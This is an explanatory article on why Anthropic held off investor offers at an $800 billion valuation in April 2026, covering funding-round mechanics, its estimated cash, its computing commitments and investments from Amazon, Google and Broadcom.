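# Why Anthropic turned down funding offers at an $800 billion valuation in April 2026

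## What investors offered and what Anthropic declined

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models and sells access to them to businesses and individuals. On 18 November 2026 it priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

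In mid-April 2026, several investors offered Anthropic new money at a valuation of about $800 billion, more than twice its valuation in the February funding round, but the company held off. At the end of May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, a round described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Anthropic gave no public reason for holding off in April, so any account of the decision has to start from the offers, and the public knows less about those than the headlines suggested.

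### How a private funding round works

A private company raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors at an agreed price. Start-ups usually label these rounds by letter. Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to a notice from its law firm, Orrick (*Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation*, 2026), and had reached Series G by February 2026.

Investors quote the price of a funding round as a valuation of the whole company. The pre-money valuation is the company's agreed worth just before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G at $380 billion post-money, so the pre-money valuation was $350 billion.

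Suppose Anthropic had 3.5 billion shares before the round (an invented number). At a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, each share is worth $100. To raise $30 billion, the company sells 300 million new shares, which brings the total to 3.8 billion shares and the post-money valuation to $380 billion. The new investors own 7.9% of the company. Someone who owned 10% before the round still has 350 million shares, but they are now only 9.2% of the company. This drop in percentage is called dilution, and it is smaller at a higher valuation because the company sells fewer new shares to raise the same money.

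A lead investor negotiates the valuation and other terms with the company and usually puts in one of the larger sums. Other investors then decide whether to join at that price. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Series G. Anthropic also named five co-leads and thirty other firms as significant investors. GIC (2026) noted that it had already invested a significant sum in the company's $13 billion Series F. Anthropic counted part of the investments that Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced earlier toward Series G's $30 billion total.

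Normally, a company that wants money opens a round, shows investors its figures and lets them compete. In a pre-emptive offer, the investor moves first. Smalera (2026), who runs the editorial side of Augment, a firm that brokers shares in private companies, describes venture capital firms bringing term sheets (short documents that set out the price and conditions of an investment) to a company that has not signalled any wish to raise money. They do this when they expect the price to keep rising. An investor who waits for the formal round will probably pay more and, with more investors competing, may get fewer shares than it wanted. A pre-emptive deal is faster for the company, but the company sells without finding out what other bidders would have paid.

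Business Insider, which broke the April story, reported that "buzzy" start-ups often receive pre-emptive offers and rebuff them (summarised in The American Bazaar, 2026). Anthropic's refusal was ordinary in that respect and made news because of the $800 billion valuation.

### The offers of April 2026

Ben Bergman of Business Insider was the first to report the offers, on 14 April. He wrote, citing unnamed sources, that venture capital firms had made Anthropic multiple offers in recent weeks to invest at valuations "as high as $800 billion".

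Bloomberg followed that evening, US time. An early version of its story, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), is time-stamped 00:06 UTC on 15 April. Citing "people familiar with the matter", it reported that Anthropic had received several offers for a new round that could value it at about $800 billion or higher, and had so far resisted them. The people also cautioned that talks were early and that a deal could fail or its details change. The full story, *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation* (Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues), credits Business Insider with reporting some of the details earlier.

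The two accounts agree on most things but differ slightly on the valuation. Bergman reported $800 billion as the top of the range, while Bloomberg put it nearer the bottom. Both can be true if most bids were around $800 billion and one or two were somewhat higher, but neither newsroom published a list of bids. Bergman also described the bidders as venture capital firms, while Bloomberg called them investors, a broader term that could also include sovereign funds like GIC, hedge funds and large corporations.

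*Anthropic draws VC interest at up to US$800 billion valuation* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Standard, relayed both reports and added that Reuters could not immediately verify either. The evidence for the offers therefore comes from anonymous sources cited by two news organisations. That is decent evidence, and the two reports agreed on the essentials, but Bloomberg knew of the earlier report when it published, and some of the same people may have spoken to both organisations.

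The investors' names, how many there were, how much each wanted to invest, and their conditions never became public.

The most important missing detail is how much money Anthropic declined, which no one outside the talks can say. The $800 billion figure was the valuation of the whole company, and the investment would have been a small fraction of it. A $1 billion offer from one venture fund and a $50 billion offer from a syndicate could both be described as offers "at $800 billion". Declining the first would make little difference to a company of Anthropic's size, while declining the second would mean passing up more than it raised in all of Series G.

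The conditions matter too, since investors can accept a high valuation in exchange for protections. A common one is the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. An offer at $800 billion with heavy protections may be worth less to the company than one at $700 billion without them. Bloomberg's sources left open whether Anthropic would accept "investors' terms" but didn't describe the terms.

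No one established whether the $800 billion was a pre-money or post-money valuation. Bloomberg compared it with Series G's $350 billion pre-money valuation, which weakly suggests it was pre-money. The two differ by the size of the round. If a company issues no other shares between rounds, its share price changes by the ratio of the new pre-money valuation to the old post-money valuation, which was $380 billion for Series G. At $800 billion pre-money, a Series G share would have risen to 2.1 times its price in two months. If the $800 billion was post-money and included $30 billion of new money, the multiple would have been 2.03. With $65 billion of new money, the amount Anthropic raised in May, it would have been 1.93, and "more than double" would have been slightly wrong as a description of the share price.

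### What "turned down" means here

Reports described Anthropic's response in stronger terms as the story spread. Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic had "so far resisted" the approaches. TechCrunch titled its follow-up *Anthropic shrugs off VC funding offers valuing it at $800B+, for now* (2026). By 17 April, Smalera had written in a heading that Anthropic had turned down $800 billion, and a technology site had published OraCore's *Why Anthropic Is Walking Away from an $800 Billion Valuation* (2026).

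Bloomberg's wording matters most because the other outlets relied on it. In a later version of the story, which Bloomberg Law posted at 13:00 UTC on 15 April, one of the sources said Anthropic had not ruled out raising new money in the coming months. Bloomberg added that it was unclear whether the company would accept the investors' terms or raise at $800 billion at all. TechCrunch similarly commented that the company's position could change and that it might need the money at some point. None of these reports mentions a board vote or a formal letter of rejection.

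Two weeks later, on 29 April, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) described Anthropic as having "previously resisted" several approaches and as now considering offers above $900 billion, with none yet accepted. "Turned down" is fair shorthand for what happened in mid-April if it means that Anthropic did not take those offers at that time. It does not mean that the company had decided against raising private money in 2026, so an explanation has to account for a delay of a few weeks rather than a decision to do without investors.

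Anthropic itself said nothing. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither Reuters nor TechCrunch had a reply by the time they published.

### OpenAI's $852 billion as the yardstick

Investors were comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a rival of similar size with a similar business and a valuation of $852 billion. Reports disagree about when OpenAI reached that valuation. TechCrunch's follow-up attributed it to a $110 billion round that closed in February, while other reports attribute it to a $122 billion round in March.

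OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, disclosed $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. OpenAI expected more investors to join as the round went on. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that the same round had closed with $122 billion in committed capital, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. That valuation dates from the close, because adding the $110 billion announced in February to the pre-money valuation would have given only $840 billion. The Anthropic offers surfaced two weeks after the close.

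Many of the investors comparing Anthropic with OpenAI owned shares in both and could see which had been the better buy. Fifteen investment firms, including Coatue, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity, Temasek and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, appear in both Anthropic's list for Series G and OpenAI's list for its March close.

On the day Bergman's story appeared, the Financial Times published an article that also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). One investor who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that buying into OpenAI's latest round made sense only if they assumed an IPO valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, about 40% above the round's valuation. With Anthropic last valued at $380 billion, the OpenAI investment had become hard to justify.

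Relative to revenue, $800 billion was not an outlandish price for the sector. The Financial Times put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year, also called run-rate revenue) at $30 billion at the end of March and OpenAI's at $25 billion in February. OpenAI's investors had paid about 34 times annualised revenue, and a buyer of Anthropic at $800 billion would have paid about 27 times. That discount depends on the accounting, however. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told her staff that Anthropic overstated its revenue by roughly $8 billion through the way it books sales made via Amazon and Google. A person close to Anthropic defended the method as proper. On Dresser's figure, the multiple rises to about 36, and Anthropic at $800 billion looks slightly more expensive than OpenAI. She had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the two companies'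 revenue figures are not directly comparable.

Buyers had already pushed Anthropic's price most of the way to $800 billion in secondary sales, in which existing shareholders sell to someone else and the company receives nothing. On Caplight, an exchange for such trades, Anthropic's implied valuation was $688 billion in mid-April, up 75% in three months, according to The American Bazaar. The offers were about 16% above that. Secondary prices are a rough guide, because the amounts for sale are usually small and some of the trading is in proxies for the shares, but they do show that other buyers also thought the February price was out of date.

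### The explanations offered at the time

Within days, commentators suggested that Anthropic refused because it had enough cash, was preparing an IPO, wanted to avoid dilution, or expected a higher price later. All four explanations are inferences, and neither Bloomberg nor TechCrunch attributed a motive to the company or anyone close to it.

The most common explanation was that Anthropic had enough cash. Smalera thought the most plausible reading was that Anthropic "doesn't need the money", and suggested that its managers might think the business could pay for its own growth. Enterprise DNA (2026), which sells data and AI training, agreed, citing Anthropic's revenue and its partnership with Google. OraCore went further and wrote that the February funding would last well into 2027.

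OraCore's claim about cash is best treated as an unsourced guess. OraCore attributed it to "insider reasoning" cited by TechCrunch, but TechCrunch's article cites no insider on Anthropic's motives. The article's only remark about Anthropic's need for money suggests the opposite, that the company might have to raise money because it had committed to spending tens of billions of dollars. OraCore also put OpenAI's valuation near $500 billion, weeks after OpenAI closed a round at $852 billion.

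The argument that Anthropic declined because of a coming IPO drew on Bloomberg's report that the company had discussed listing as soon as October. Smalera reasoned that selling shares privately and then publicly a few months later at a different price would look awkward to both sets of buyers. A private sale would also bring in new investors with expectations about governance just when the company wanted freedom to act. Enterprise DNA argued that a private round would complicate the pricing of the IPO and that it was better to let the public market set the price. Smalera was not a disinterested observer, since his employer makes its money from trading in private shares and gains from excitement about a coming IPO, but that does not make him wrong.

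Of the proposed reasons, avoiding dilution had the least support. OraCore gave this reason, again wrongly crediting TechCrunch, but confused the idea by describing a new round "without issuing fresh shares", which would bring the company no money. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (15 April 2026) includes two guesses, one of them the related idea that Anthropic wanted to control who owned its shares before an IPO.

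The other guess there was that Anthropic expected to get a better price by waiting. Smalera likewise suggested that the company might believe the public market would value it more highly. OraCore raised nearly the opposite possibility, that $800 billion was dangerously high. If Anthropic accepted it and growth then slowed, its next round might have to be at a lower valuation, which would hurt employees who hold shares and make hiring harder.

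## Anthropic's cash and its computing bills in April 2026

In April, the claim that Anthropic had enough cash was a guess, because the company did not publish accounts. Outsiders could check it from 26 October 2026, when Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO. The S-1 gives the company's cash at the end of 2025 and on 30 June 2026. Between those dates Anthropic refused the offers and also received a great deal of new money, so the April balance has to be worked out from those figures.

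### Estimating the April balance

Anthropic held $20.3 billion in cash and investments on 31 December 2025, according to StockAnalysis's *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Financials Overview*. Its Series G round added $30 billion in February, bringing the total to $50.3 billion before counting any cash the business generated or used in the first quarter.

Reports on the S-1 give cash flow only for the first half of 2026 as a whole. However, quarterly revenue and operating results are either reported or can be worked out by subtraction, and they narrow down first-quarter cash flow fairly well.

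| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | about $3.4 billion (by subtraction) | $5.6 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating result | loss of about $1.67 billion (by subtraction) | profit of $974 million | loss of $693 million |
| Cash flow from operations | not reported | not reported | $3.93 billion |

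The quarterly revenue figures come from Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The operating results come from Parekh (2026), who went through the filing in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The half-year computing bill comes from Eastmoney's *融资能力无敌！Anthropic手握1317亿美元现金 超英伟达苹果总和* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's cash holdings. The cash flow figures come from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

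Over the half-year, Anthropic made a small operating loss but took in almost $4 billion more cash than it paid out, a gap of about $4.6 billion between the two measures. Part of the gap is share-based pay, which counts as an expense but uses no cash. Anthropic's own adjusted figure, which excludes share-based pay and some other items, was an operating profit of $1.62 billion. The remaining $2.3 billion or so probably reflects timing, with customers paying before Anthropic books the revenue, or Anthropic paying its bills after it books the costs.

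Anthropic's first-quarter cash flow depends on how that $4.6 billion was split between the quarters. If the split was even, operations brought in about $0.6 billion in cash between January and March, but if all of it belonged to the second quarter, they used about $1.7 billion. Spending on buildings and equipment hardly changes the result, since it was only $482 million for the whole half-year. Either way, the cash balance changed by no more than a couple of billion dollars in the first quarter, and it can't have changed much in the first two weeks of April.

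The estimate for mid-April is therefore about $50 billion.

This estimate is uncertain mainly because it depends on when investors paid. If part of the Microsoft and Nvidia money in Series G was still outstanding in April, the balance was lower. It may also have been higher. Parekh reports that financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half. Series G and the $65 billion Series H in May account for $95 billion of that, which leaves $15.8 billion from other sources or from investments counted elsewhere. If all $15.8 billion had arrived by mid-April, Anthropic had about $66 billion. A range of roughly $45 billion to $65 billion covers most plausible cases.

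The reported starting balance appears accurate. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, about $30.3 billion of it by the end of 2025. According to StockAnalysis, it burned $10.1 billion from 2023 to 2025, including equipment purchases. That leaves $20.2 billion, almost exactly the reported balance.

### How long $50 billion would have lasted

The usual way to judge whether a start-up needs money is to divide its cash by its burn rate. In 2025 Anthropic burned about $2.8 billion, including equipment purchases, less than half of the $5.7 billion it burned in 2024. At the 2025 rate, $50 billion would have lasted about 18 years.

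A more cautious estimate counts the whole first-quarter operating loss as cash spent. At that rate, about $6.7 billion a year, the money would have lasted seven and a half years. Even if every customer had left in mid-April and Anthropic had kept spending at its first-quarter rate of about $6.4 billion a quarter, it could have paid its bills for almost two years.

At the spending rate of the time, Anthropic had a runway of 18 years, so OraCore's unsourced guess that the February money would last well into 2027 was, if anything, too cautious. But that rate was not going to hold, because computing costs, Anthropic's largest bill, rose by about two-thirds from the first quarter to the second. The 18-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long the money would last.

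Revenue grew faster still. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, about 71 cents in the first quarter of 2026, and 48 cents in the second. The first quarter of 2026 was the last one the company had closed when it held off the investors. It was still making an operating loss then, but it could see its finances improving. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, noted that by early June the press was reporting that the company expected its first operating profit in the second quarter.

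The figures for the first half give some support to Smalera's suggestion in April that Anthropic's managers thought the business could pay for its own growth. Cash from operations covered all running costs, including computing, and left about $3.45 billion after spending on equipment. Whether the business could keep paying for its growth depended on the contracts for later years.

### Why the June balance misleads about April

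Most of the commentary in October used the balance at the end of June, which was much larger. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He concluded that it "has spent very little money" and is profitable.

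His numbers match other readings of the filing. Eastmoney reports a balance of $131.7 billion on 30 June, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. That was more than Nvidia and Apple held combined. Tully gives $122 billion, which matches neither the total nor the cash alone. The $3.9 billion is the cash generated by operations, before equipment purchases and excluding money from investors, whereas most of the balance came from investors.

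At least $65 billion of the June balance, almost half, came from Series H, which Anthropic announced on 28 May. On the estimate above, about $80 billion of the balance arrived after mid-April. In April, the equivalent of Mowshowitz's summary would have been that Anthropic had raised about $60 billion and had about $50 billion left. That was still a very comfortable position, but not one of the largest cash piles in America. The June balance is not a sound explanation for the April refusal because it includes the proceeds of the round that followed.

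Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131.7 billion on hand. The difference, roughly $9.4 billion, is how much it had used beyond its income over its whole life. Its total spending was far higher, including almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 alone, but its customers paid for most of it. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter but not over the half-year. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly a noncash charge on notes that convert into shares.

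### What Anthropic had agreed to buy

The case against "it didn't need the money" rests on contracts for computing capacity. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips that mostly sit in other companies' data centres, and it reserves that capacity in advance. These are the main contracts for which a size or a date is public:

| Supplier | Size | Term | Signed or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $30 billion | not announced | November 2025 |
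| Google and Broadcom | several gigawatts of capacity | from 2027 | early April 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services | over $100 billion, up to 5 gigawatts | ten years | 20 April 2026 |
| SpaceX, first contract | $1.25 billion a month, about $45 billion in all | to May 2029 | May 2026 |
| SpaceX, all contracts | up to $120.5 billion | to 2029 | May to October 2026 |
| Leases for Anthropic's own chip programme | $125.2 billion before interest | five years | from about 30 September 2026 |

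Only the first two rows predate the refusal. The Amazon contract came six days after Business Insider's story. Augment Pulse, the newsletter of Smalera's employer, describes it as a commitment to spend more than $100 billion over ten years, including on Amazon's Trainium chips, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates it to 20 April. A contract of that size takes longer than six days to negotiate, so Anthropic's managers must have known they were about to commit to it when they were holding off investors in mid-April. It therefore belongs in any account of what they expected to owe.

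Anthropic's contract with SpaceX became public through SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which relays CNBC's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first quarter of 2026. It is not known whether the two companies were already in talks in mid-April.

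Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. The clause cuts Anthropic's firm obligation from about $45 billion to about $3.75 billion at any one time, but SpaceX, whose xAI division sells competing models, could also use it to withdraw the capacity. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to keep spare cash beyond what it needs to pay for its existing contracts.

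Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, dated $417 billion of Anthropic's computing deals to 31 December 2025, which is probably too early. That date would put far more of the commitments before the refusal, and would mean that Anthropic had promised eight times its April cash before Series G even closed. But the sum is too large to leave out both the Amazon and the SpaceX contracts, which came in April and May. Anthropic closes its annual accounts on 31 December, so it more likely signed these contracts in the following months and listed them in a note to those accounts.

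The total for mid-April is therefore uncertain, but it was at most about $490 billion. Eastmoney reports that on 30 June Anthropic owed an estimated $321.4 billion in future lease payments and $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum purchases, or $587 billion together. Subtracting the $100 billion for Amazon gives the upper limit for mid-April. The true figure was probably much lower, since the June total also includes other contracts from May and June. Even a quarter of $490 billion would have been more than twice the company's cash.

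### Why the reported totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $475 billion to more than $800 billion, and most of them appeared in the same week of October. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company left its own total blank in the first public version of the S-1, which has the words "more than $" and then a gap. Journalists therefore added up the individual contracts themselves, and they made different choices about what to include.

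Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments depend most on whether they include leases of chips and other equipment as well as purchases of cloud capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn and Herrera, 2026) counts at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and a total of as much as $750 billion with the chip leases included.

Some contracts set a minimum payment, while others give Anthropic the right to buy "up to" a certain amount, which it may never have to pay. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts and reported that 70% of it, $441 billion, is non-cancellable, meaning that Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, from a news site that writes with AI assistance, gives a similar split, with about $431 billion in minimum payments and $206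 billion that depends on what Anthropic orders or what suppliers deliver. The $431 billion to $441 billion range is the better figure for judging whether Anthropic might run out of cash.

Interest probably accounts for some of the rest. Forlini puts rent, excluding interest, at $125.2 billion for five-year leases under Anthropic's programme to equip data centres itself. Parekh lists about $161 billion in five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom. These may well be largely the same leases, with the financing cost included only in Parekh's figure.

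The total also depends on the date. Eastmoney reports that contracts Anthropic signed or amended after 30 June added about $245 billion in minimum payments. With the $587 billion owed at the end of June, that makes $832 billion, close to the figure of about $800 billion that both Parekh and Mowshowitz use. A lower total of $518 billion had circulated in September. New contracts explain most of the rise from September to October, but not all of it, because $518 billion is less than Anthropic already owed at the end of June. Whoever compiled the September figure must have left out some contracts or counted them more narrowly.

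These totals show how quickly Anthropic's obligations grew, though none of them is for April. By October, Anthropic had added at least $345 billion to what it owed in mid-April, counting only the Amazon contract and contracts signed after June.

### When the payments fall due

A company can manage $500 billion in commitments if the payments are spread over enough time. Forlini divides the contracts into two groups. The larger group, worth $417 billion, starts in 2026 and 2027 and runs for one to 20 years. The other, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, starts between 2028 and 2031. So in April 2026, most of the capacity Anthropic was ordering did not yet exist, and most of the payments were at least a year away.

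Anthropic usually buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense only when the capacity becomes available, according to Eastmoney's account of the S-1. The $5.6 billion it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026 was therefore mostly for capacity ordered between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, when it was a far smaller company. Orders placed in April 2026 would appear as expenses between April and October 2027. The first-half accounts look healthy next to the commitments because of this delay, so they are a poor guide to the bills Anthropic needed to save for.

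The Amazon contract averages at least $10 billion a year, though the payments will probably start low and rise as Amazon delivers capacity. The SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year from the start. Together they add about $25 billion a year, nearly twice what Anthropic was paying for all its computing at the first-quarter rate. Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments total about $440 billion, which would come to $44 billion a year if paid evenly over ten years, or $88 billion a year over five. Its estimated April cash balance would cover about a year of payments at the lower rate, or seven months at the higher one.

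Anthropic expects to pay these bills from customer revenue rather than savings, as it did in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, it took in about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, an extra $25 billion of computing capacity would come with an extra $52 billion of revenue, enough to cover the contracts with $27 billion left over.

Customers have committed to very little of that revenue, however. About 80% of first-half revenue came from fees that depend on how much a business uses Claude, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered, compared with the $587 billion it had contracted to pay. Anthropic acknowledged in the S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the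 cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments. To reduce the mismatch, it has offered businesses lower prices if they commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years.

The type of spending was changing too. Until the autumn of 2026 Anthropic mostly rented finished capacity, and the supplier paid for the chips. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre, which explains how Anthropic could have a $9 billion half-year computing bill but buy only $482 million of equipment. Around the end of September it began to buy or lease chips itself and place them in buildings that partners run for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. The company expects this to be cheaper in the long run, but it requires much more capital at the start. No report shows that the plan was settled in April. If it was under discussion then, Anthropic had another reason to expect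 that it would need a lot of money within a year or two.

### Rao's account of why Anthropic raises money

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview on 13 May 2026, four weeks after the refusal and two weeks before Series H, that the company has to order computing capacity years ahead. He described its demand forecast as a "cone of uncertainty", a range that widens further into the future. Capital lets the company place those orders before it knows how much its customers will buy.

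Anthropic's recent history shows how wide the range of possible revenue can be. The company took in $376 million in the first three months of 2025. Five quarters later, its quarterly revenue was $11.6 billion, 31 times as much. Five quarters is also about the time between ordering computing capacity and receiving it. Fivefold growth would have been a very ambitious assumption for almost any other company, but someone who had ordered capacity on that basis in early 2025 would have ended up with far too little. Growth can also fall short of expectations. Williams cites press reports that revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% after more than doubling the quarter before. He treats the reason for the slowdown as the biggest open question about the company's finances.

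Suppose, using invented figures, that in April 2026 Anthropic orders computing capacity that will cost $40 billion a year from late 2027, enough to serve customers who pay $80 billion a year. Its other costs are $10 billion a year. If customers pay the full $80 billion, the company makes $30 billion a year. If they pay only $30 billion, it loses $20 billion a year, because it can't cancel the capacity. With $50 billion in the bank, it could survive those losses for two and a half years, long enough for demand to catch up or for some contracts to expire.

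If the company instead orders twice as much capacity, for $80 billion a year, it can serve $160 billion of demand in the good case. In the bad case, it loses $60 billion in the first year and runs out of money before the year ends. With $115 billion in the bank, which is $50 billion plus the amount Anthropic raised in May, it would last almost two years. The extra money doesn't buy any computing on the day it arrives, but it lets the company place the larger order without its survival depending on the forecast.

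Anthropic holds this cash against bad outcomes, as an insurer holds capital, and hopes never to spend it. The balance can therefore look excessive next to current costs and still be too small for the orders the company wants to place. It is hard to say how much would have been enough in April, because that depends on how much capacity Anthropic planned to order and how bad an outcome within its range of forecasts it wanted to be able to withstand, and neither is public.

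Anthropic's contracts support Rao's argument. It had signed with Amazon three weeks before he spoke, and its S-1, for which it is legally liable, describes the same mismatch between fixed costs and uncertain revenue. Rao did have an interest in making the argument, since Anthropic was reportedly weighing the offers above $900 billion by then, and a finance chief who may be about to raise a very large sum will naturally describe doing so as prudent.

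### Cash now and cash later

In mid-April Anthropic had about $50 billion, its operations were burning little or no cash, and its large contracts would mostly begin to cost money in 2027 or later. It could wait a few weeks, or even a few months, to raise money without risking a missed payment. Unlike many start-ups, it did not have to accept the offer in front of it to avoid running out of money within the year.

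But Anthropic was about to commit more than $100 billion to a single supplier and would soon take on another contract larger than its first-quarter computing bill. Smalera's reading in April, that Anthropic "doesn't need the money", was right about getting through 2026, but the company did need the money to order capacity for 2027 and 2028 with a reasonable margin for error.

The cash explanation also doesn't fit what happened in May. If Anthropic refused money in April because it had enough cash, it had just as good a reason to refuse six weeks later, when it took $65 billion. Nothing in the accounts suggests that its operations drained its cash between mid-April and the end of May, and the business was making an operating profit in the second quarter. The Amazon and SpaceX contracts had added to its obligations in the meantime, which may have led it to raise money sooner, but Anthropic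 almost certainly expected the Amazon contract when it held off the first bidders. Its cash allowed it to delay, but it must have had another reason for doing so.

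## Money from Amazon, Google and Broadcom as an alternative

While venture investors waited for an answer in April, Anthropic was completing deals with the companies that supply its chips and data centres. On 20 April, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later. Google followed on 24 April with $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later. The chip designer Broadcom had already agreed, on 31 March, to finance up to $42 billion of chip rent. The deals total up to $107 billion, but only $15 billion was cash that Anthropic could spend straight away.

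| | Amazon | Google | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 20 April | 24 April | 31 March |
| Paid at once | $5 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| Held back | up to $20 billion | up to $30 billion | up to $42 billion |
| Condition for the rest | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic meets performance targets | chip rent falls due |
| Form | nonvoting preferred stock, then convertible notes or common stock | equity, with an option on nonvoting shares at the IPO | convertible notes |
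| Valuation for the first payment | $350 billion pre-money | $350 billion pre-money | none |

### What Amazon and Google agreed to pay

Amazon had already put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares under agreed conditions. Its April investment bought preferred stock, which has a claim ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed on 30 April, Anthropic could draw none of the other $20 billion at first. Parts of the money become available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to take them. In return, Amazon gets new convertible notes or, once Anthropic has listed, ordinary shares. The arrangement ends 30 months after a listing.

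The release of this money therefore depends on Amazon's performance, not Anthropic's. Anthropic gains the right to draw cash about when Amazon delivers capacity and starts billing for it.

Amazon could also put up to $5 billion into Anthropic's later funding rounds, and any such investment would reduce the $20 billion. It invested the full $5 billion in Series H, leaving $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That took Amazon's total investment to $18 billion. A Reuters list of investors published by KSL, *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, gives a lower figure of "at least $13 billion", which appears to leave out the Series H purchase.

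Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1 also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. It is unclear what counts toward the cap. On 31 March Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $32.0 billion and its notes at $42.2 billion. Together they come to almost 20% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, while the preferred stock alone comes to about 8%. The cap probably excludes notes that have not yet converted, or limits only new purchases. But according to AllMind, it applies when Anthropic draws money in exchange for ordinary shares after a listing, so Anthropic may not be able to draw the full $15 billion that way.

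Anthropic said Google would invest the additional $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo reports that Google can tie the money to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the figures. Nolan (2026) describes Google's position as simpler than Amazon's mix of stock and notes, and in June valued Google's stake of about 14% at roughly $135 billion.

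A related March 2026 agreement lets Google buy up to $10 billion of nonvoting shares at the IPO price. EconoTimes reports that such a purchase would reduce the money left under a linked financing agreement, presumably the one for $30 billion. Google could therefore make part of its later investment at the full market price.

Most of the $15.8 billion in first-half financing from outside Series G and Series H was probably the $15 billion that Amazon and Google paid up front. If so, that money arrived after Anthropic turned down the offers, and the company had close to $50 billion in cash in mid-April.

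### Why the suppliers paid less than half of $800 billion

Amazon and Google both bought at February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion. Amazon's later accounts support this. Including the April purchase, its preferred stock was worth $37 billion at the February price. Series H priced Anthropic's shares at roughly 2.3 to 2.4 times that price, which would add $47 billion to $51 billion. Amazon recorded a $50.5 billion gain for the quarter. If it had bought its April shares at an $800 billion valuation, the gain would have been about $6 billion smaller.

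An $800 billion pre-money valuation implied a share price 2.1 times February's. At that price, the shares that Amazon and Google bought for $15 billion would have cost about $31.6 billion. The $16.6 billion difference is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) noted that Amazon seemed to have negotiated better terms than other recent investors. Anthropic did not explain the price Amazon and Google paid, so the possible reasons for it are inferences.

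Anthropic may have agreed on the price with Amazon and Google before the venture offers arrived. Google's agreement on IPO shares dates from March, and Amazon's April shares were Series G stock, the class Anthropic sold in February. Amazon and Google may also have held earlier rights to buy at the Series G price, but that is a guess based on the fact that large investors often negotiate a right to take part in a round.

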